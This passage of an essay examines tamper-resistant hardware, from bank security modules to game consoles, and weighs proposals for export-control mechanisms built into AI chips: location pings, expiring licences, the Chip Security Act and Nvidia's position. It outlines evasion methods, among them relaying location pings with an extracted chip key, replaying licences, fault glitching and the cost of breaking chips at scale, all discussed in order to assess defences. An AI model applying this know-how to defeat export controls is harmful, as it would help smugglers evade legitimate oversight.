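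Erasing the keys can also fail. One module's memory had held the same keys for years and taken on their pattern, so about 90% of the relevant bits came back when the power returned. A chip cooled below about −20°C keeps its contents for seconds without power. Liquid nitrogen extends this to minutes, which is long enough for an attacker to cut through the barrier and move the chip to another circuit. Good modules therefore also erase their keys when they detect extreme cold or radiation.

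IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had all these defences. It was the first commercial product certified to the US government's highest level of tamper resistance at the time. IBM designed it to resist "funded organisations", its term for teams of specialists with great resources. Anderson and his students attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware.

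Most banks ran an IBM program on the 4758 security module that accepted a long list of commands, many of them for compatibility with older equipment. Anderson and Mike Bond found that someone with access to the bank's computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module reveal PINs or keys, without opening the case or setting off an alarm. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a buffer overflow in another company's module that let them install their own firmware and download every secret in the module. Some banks now buy firewalls to protect their security modules from hostile software.

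Anderson writes that banks "pay top dollar" for these devices, of which tens of thousands are in use, compared with billions of single-chip devices such as smartcards. The sensors also raise false alarms. An aircraft hold can reach −40°C, cold enough to make a module destroy its keys in transit, and Anderson's group bought some on eBay that arrived dead. A bank can send staff to reload the keys, but a console maker could not ask the owner to do that, since the owner is the suspected attacker. It would have to take back every console that got too cold in transit.

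The 4758's hardware still has a better record than any console in the table, though against only one determined university group. Banks also helped protect their modules by keeping them in locked rooms and sending a guard with the maintenance engineer, although Anderson doubted that the guard would understand what the engineer was doing.

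## What the record implies for rules enforced by AI chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are proposed functions in an AI chip or its firmware that report on the chip's use or restrict it. The chip's owner may want the restrictions to fail, as many console owners did, whereas a bank that buys a tamper-resistant module wants it to work and will keep it in a locked room.

Much of the interest in rules enforced by AI chips comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped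 them to China. Setting up such a company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it.

### What a chip could check

The simplest proposal is a location check. In a secure version, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

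*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is about 300,000 km a second. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 600 km, and mainland China is more than 2,000 km away. An owner can delay a reply but cannot hurry it, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but never that it is far from one. A slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from a bad connection. CNAS thought that checks of this kind, precise enough to identify a country, were ready to implement.

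A second proposal is for chips to report on the work they do. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe signed statements about how much computation a training run used. They also suggest that auditors could test a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which its developer wants to keep secret.

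Chips could also limit how many other chips they can connect to over very fast links. Developers often train the largest models on more than 100,000 chips joined by such links. A chip with this limit would still be useful for smaller jobs. CNAS wants exporters to be able to update the limit, because training methods change faster than chips do.

An expiring licence is stricter, because the chip stops or slows down without one. The supplier could sign a message containing the chip's serial number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 30 days' work. The chip verifies the signature, checks that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip computes. Proposers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. An attacker with a leaked signing key could forge licences, as hackers forged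 Sony's software. Attackers could also reuse an old licence if they found a way to reset the chip's record of licence numbers, or they could glitch the comparison that rejects a bad licence.

James Petrie, who worked with O'Gara on the 2025 report, also helped write a more ambitious design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It would put a programmable processor beside each AI chip to check whatever rules the parties had agreed on, and seal both in an enclosure that responds to tampering, like the one around a bank's security module.

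According to O'Gara and colleagues, some of these functions may need only new firmware, because AI chips already have secure boot and protected enclaves. Attackers defeated these technologies on consoles and, in 2025, on servers. The proposers acknowledge the problem. CNAS wrote that commercial mechanisms are not normally designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware, and that they "must be significantly hardened". O'Gara and colleagues wrote that protection against attackers "up to and including state-level actors" still needs research.

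### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters before the bill's introduction in May 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology for tracking. He wanted rules on chip location and rules that would stop a chip from starting without a valid export licence.

The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, is mainly about location. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody has diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the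 Act passes.

The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Inspections, company declarations and location signals could all satisfy the Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip enforcing its rules.

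Rehman, who has no legal background, objected that buyers can prepare for periodic audits and said inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. The Malaysian case supports this. Location checks also don't detect remote use. If a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Singapore, the chip stays there and passes every check. Congress has a separate bill on remote access, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

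By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include three chip-export measures, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In November, Newsroom America had named the Act as one of three bills under consideration. The final text was due within days. The main bill in the package is a different one, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and does not depend on the chips' security.

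### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (not the Huang who hacked the Xbox), told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* reported that the company's position at the time was that it could not track its chips after export.

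That August, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, set out the company's objection in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers or hostile governments who gained control of a built-in way to disable chips could use it against every customer. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a government back door, in which researchers found serious flaws. He accepted functions like a phone's remote wipe, because the owner chooses to use them.

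Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*, relayed a report that Nvidia's software monitors a chip's performance and can roughly locate the chip from the delay in its communication with servers. Nvidia calls the product Fleet Intelligence and offers it to customers for monitoring their own chips. The company would not tell reporters whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers decide whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it out.

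The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the report. Both statements could be true, because estimating the location of a cooperative customer's chip is easy. Getting a reliable answer from a chip whose owner wants to deceive the server is harder, and console makers struggled with that problem for 25 years.

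Later events contradicted the claim that nobody was smuggling chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, with smuggling (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). On 3 December Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he acknowledged smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

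A location check cannot reach a chip that is still in its box. Jensen Huang said computers often stayed boxed for weeks or months at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose shipments Nvidia had tried to inspect. Megaspeed eventually seemed unwilling to let Nvidia check every box, he said, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales to the company, though Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. The strictest option in the Act would have a chip signal its location only when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A missing signal would therefore be suspicious only if the buyer had to start each chip by a certain date.

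### A requirement for each failure

Each console failure suggests something that a chip with built-in rules would need.

| What failed | What an AI chip would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every Xbox had the same secret key | No secret that all chips share | An attacker steals one chip's key and impersonates that chip |
| Sony repeated a number in its signatures | Signing keys in audited hardware, with regular tests of the signatures | An insider or a government gets the maker to sign something harmful |
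| The Switch's boot ROM did not check a length | Small boot code that outsiders review before manufacture | The reviewers miss an error |
| Glitches defeated correct code on the Xbox 360 and Xbox One | Fault resistance that independent laboratories have tested | A patient attacker keeps trying |
| Microsoft used unsuitable ciphers, and could not revoke a weak loader on the slimmer Xbox 360 | Replaceable algorithms, and a version check in the earliest stage | The code that makes the replacement is itself permanent |

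Giving each chip a separate key limits the damage if one key is stolen, but that one key can be all a smuggler needs to hide the chip it came from. Suppose he extracts the key from a chip in Singapore, copies it to an ordinary computer there, and sends the chip to Shenzhen. The computer answers every ping promptly and with a valid signature. Nintendo's server could detect a copied game because the ticket did not match the console's certificate, but in this case there is no mismatch to detect, and the smuggled chip never contacts the server. Expiring licences would not reveal the move either, because the computer could collect them and the smuggler could forward them to Shenzhen. A physical inspection in Singapore would reveal that the chip was missing.

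The maker's signing key would be much more valuable to an attacker, who could use it to approve firmware or licences for every chip the company had sold. The maker could make theft by one insider harder by requiring several employees at different sites to approve each signature. This would not reassure a foreign buyer who fears that a court or an intelligence agency will order the company to sign.

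Making algorithms replaceable makes it harder to keep boot code small, and every option adds code that might contain a mistake. The Xbox One's boot ROM was a reasonable compromise. It required two different kinds of signature on the next stage and still had only about 19 KB of code. An AI chip could do the same and leave everything else to a loader that the maker can update. Its boot ROM would also have to check the loader's version against the fuses itself, which the boot ROM in the slimmer Xbox 360 did not do.

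Publishing the boot code would help attackers time a glitch, but they usually get the code anyway. A review by people as skilled as the groups that found the Switch's boot ROM error would have been far more useful a year before production.

AI chips could resist fault attacks much better than consoles, because their makers could more easily let a chip lock itself. A data centre whose chip locked by accident could return it to the supplier, whereas console makers would have had to deal with millions of households. Suppose a glitch works once in 10,000 tries, as on the Xbox One, and the chip locks permanently after 20 failed starts. The chance of success on any one chip is about 0.2%, so an attacker would ruin roughly 500 chips for each success, at a cost of $15 million if each chip costs $30,000. But attackers could also target the counter that limits failed starts. Hackers removed the Xbox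 360's limit of five restarts by rewriting the software that enforced it, and Gaasedelen's first glitch on the Xbox One defeated the reading of a fuse.

### Data centres and living rooms

Console makers never knew which homes contained a modified console. A cluster large enough to train a leading AI model fills a building and needs a large electricity supply, so it is much harder to hide than a modified console. O'Gara and colleagues put high-end AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, and only a handful of companies develop frontier models. An inspector could count the chips, look for interposers on the memory slots and take a sample away to examine.

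A console with a few good games could stay offline for years, but AI companies want new firmware, repairs and replacement parts, which gives the supplier regular opportunities to check the chips it sold. Expiring licences would make this contact mandatory. CNAS points out that such licences could also force owners to install security updates, much as Sony did by making new PlayStation 3 games require new firmware.

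Enforcement is also easier because training a leading model takes many chips, whereas one person with a single hacked console can publish a game for everyone. If the rules failed on 1% of five million chips, and each of those 50,000 chips belonged to a different owner, no owner would gain much. It would be a serious failure if all 50,000 were in one building. A maker may therefore be able to prevent large violations even if it cannot prevent every violation.

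However, CNAS notes that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware a developer needs for any given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a limit that stopped a dangerous project with 10,000 chips today would have to stop one with 1,250 in three years. And once somebody has trained a forbidden model, disabling the chips would not remove it, because its weights are a file that anyone can copy, like a game.

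The attackers would also be different. A government that wanted to use restricted chips could afford the attacks on silicon that console hackers rarely tried, and could place employees at a supplier. It would control the building where the chips were kept and could refuse to admit inspectors.

### The price of breaking 10,000 chips

An attacker can reasonably spend more to break a more expensive chip. Microsoft aimed to make an attack on one Xbox One cost $600, which is only 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

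In a hypothetical example, a company paid $300 million for 10,000 such chips and wants to remove their restrictions. Finding a class break costs $5 million and applying it costs $500 a chip, for a total of $10 million, or about 3% of the hardware's price. If the chips share no weakness and each needs $10,000 of separate work, the total is $100 million, or about 33%.

More generally, if the research costs *F*, each chip costs *P* and the work on each chip costs *w*, breaking *n* chips adds

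(*F* + *nw*)/(*nP*)

to the price. Someone with only 100 chips would spend $5.05 million on the class break to unlock hardware worth $3 million, which makes no sense. The share falls to 10% at 2,000 chips and keeps falling after that. A class break therefore favours the large buyers whom the rules are mainly meant to restrain, unless somebody publishes or sells the method, in which case small buyers benefit too.

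The separate work on each chip costs 33% at any scale. A determined buyer might still pay that, but the labour may be harder to find than the money. If the $10,000 pays for 50 hours of skilled work on each chip, the company needs 500,000 hours, or about 250 specialists for a year. An operation of that size is difficult to staff and to keep secret.

Tamper protection adds another cost if it destroys chips. If one chip in five fails during the work, the company has to buy and process 12,500 to get 10,000 working ones. At $40,000 each, including labour, the total is $500 million, two-thirds more than the hardware alone would have cost. The prices are invented, so the total is not an estimate of what a real attack would cost. But the example suggests that defences that make the attacker repeat expensive work on every chip are much more worth paying for than ones that only make the first break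 harder.

### AI as a finder of flaws

AI may reduce *F*, the cost of finding the first break. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and its attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Halving the strength of a scheme meant to take 2^128 operations to break leaves 2^64, which is within reach of a large organisation.

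HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and nobody had deployed it. A chipmaker that had built HAWK into a boot ROM as the only way to check signatures could not have replaced it in chips already made. Microsoft's practice of requiring two kinds of signature looks much more valuable after this result, provided the two rely on different mathematics.

If AI cut the cost of the research in the invented example from $5 million to $500,000, the company with 10,000 chips would pay just under 2% of its hardware's price for the class break instead of about 3%, which would hardly change its decision. The owner of 100 chips would pay 18% instead of 168%. Cheaper research would matter most to small attackers, who could not justify the expense before, and would let large ones make several more attempts to find a break.

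Defenders have access to the same tools and can use them first. An AI reviewer with the source code of the Switch's boot ROM would probably have noticed that the ROM copied data before comparing the lengths. Codex found comparable errors in Switch 2 software without the source code. Makers can also have AI agents try thousands of simulated glitches on a chip design before manufacturing it, much as Gaasedelen used simulations to plan his attack.

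A chipmaker has to find the flaws in its boot ROM before manufacture, using the AI available then. If the chip stays in use for six years, attackers can search the same code with each new model released in that time. By contrast, the maker can keep searching and repairing any code that it can update. AI therefore strengthens the case for putting as little as possible in permanent code.

### Where supporters and sceptics part

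Supporters can reasonably compare these mechanisms with current export controls. Exporters check buyers against a government blacklist that a new shell company can evade, and Nvidia's inspectors looked at boxes until a customer stopped them. Many smugglers are traders and have no chip laboratories. A location check that they cannot easily fake would expose some of them and show which resellers to investigate, even if a few experts could defeat it. CNAS argues that the realistic alternatives are blanket bans, which catch many harmless customers, or intrusive surveillance of what people do with AI. The Xbox One shows that a careful design can withstand attacks by the public for twelve years, longer than most data centres keep a chip.

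Sceptics can accept all of this and still object to relaxing export controls on the strength of it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that trustworthy monitoring could let American companies sell to more countries, although they add that the confidence needed to roll back controls might have to be "extremely high". If a government relaxed a ban because it trusted the chips, a secret break would leave it worse off than before, because the chips would keep reporting that everything was in order. In 2025, researchers forged such attestations from Intel's servers with less than $1,000 of equipment.

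The other serious objection is about control. A licence server that can stop every AI chip would tempt intruders, and a government could use it against buyers who had not broken any agreement. Critics of Palladium asked who would write the rules for a PC, and a hospital or a foreign ministry could ask the same about its AI chips. Foreign customers might therefore buy elsewhere. Supporters propose open designs and limits on what a chip reports, which would help with privacy but would not change who holds the signing key.

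The two sides largely agree that an owner with enough money and time can break a chip. They disagree about how much should depend on the chip staying secure. For detecting ordinary smuggling, a check that sometimes fails is still useful, particularly if inspectors follow up suspicious results. In an agreement between rival states, each state would have to assume that the other had the laboratories to break the chips it owned. The chips could still support inspections, but if a state refused inspectors and offered only its chips' signed statements, its rival would have to rely on hardware that the refusing state controlled.
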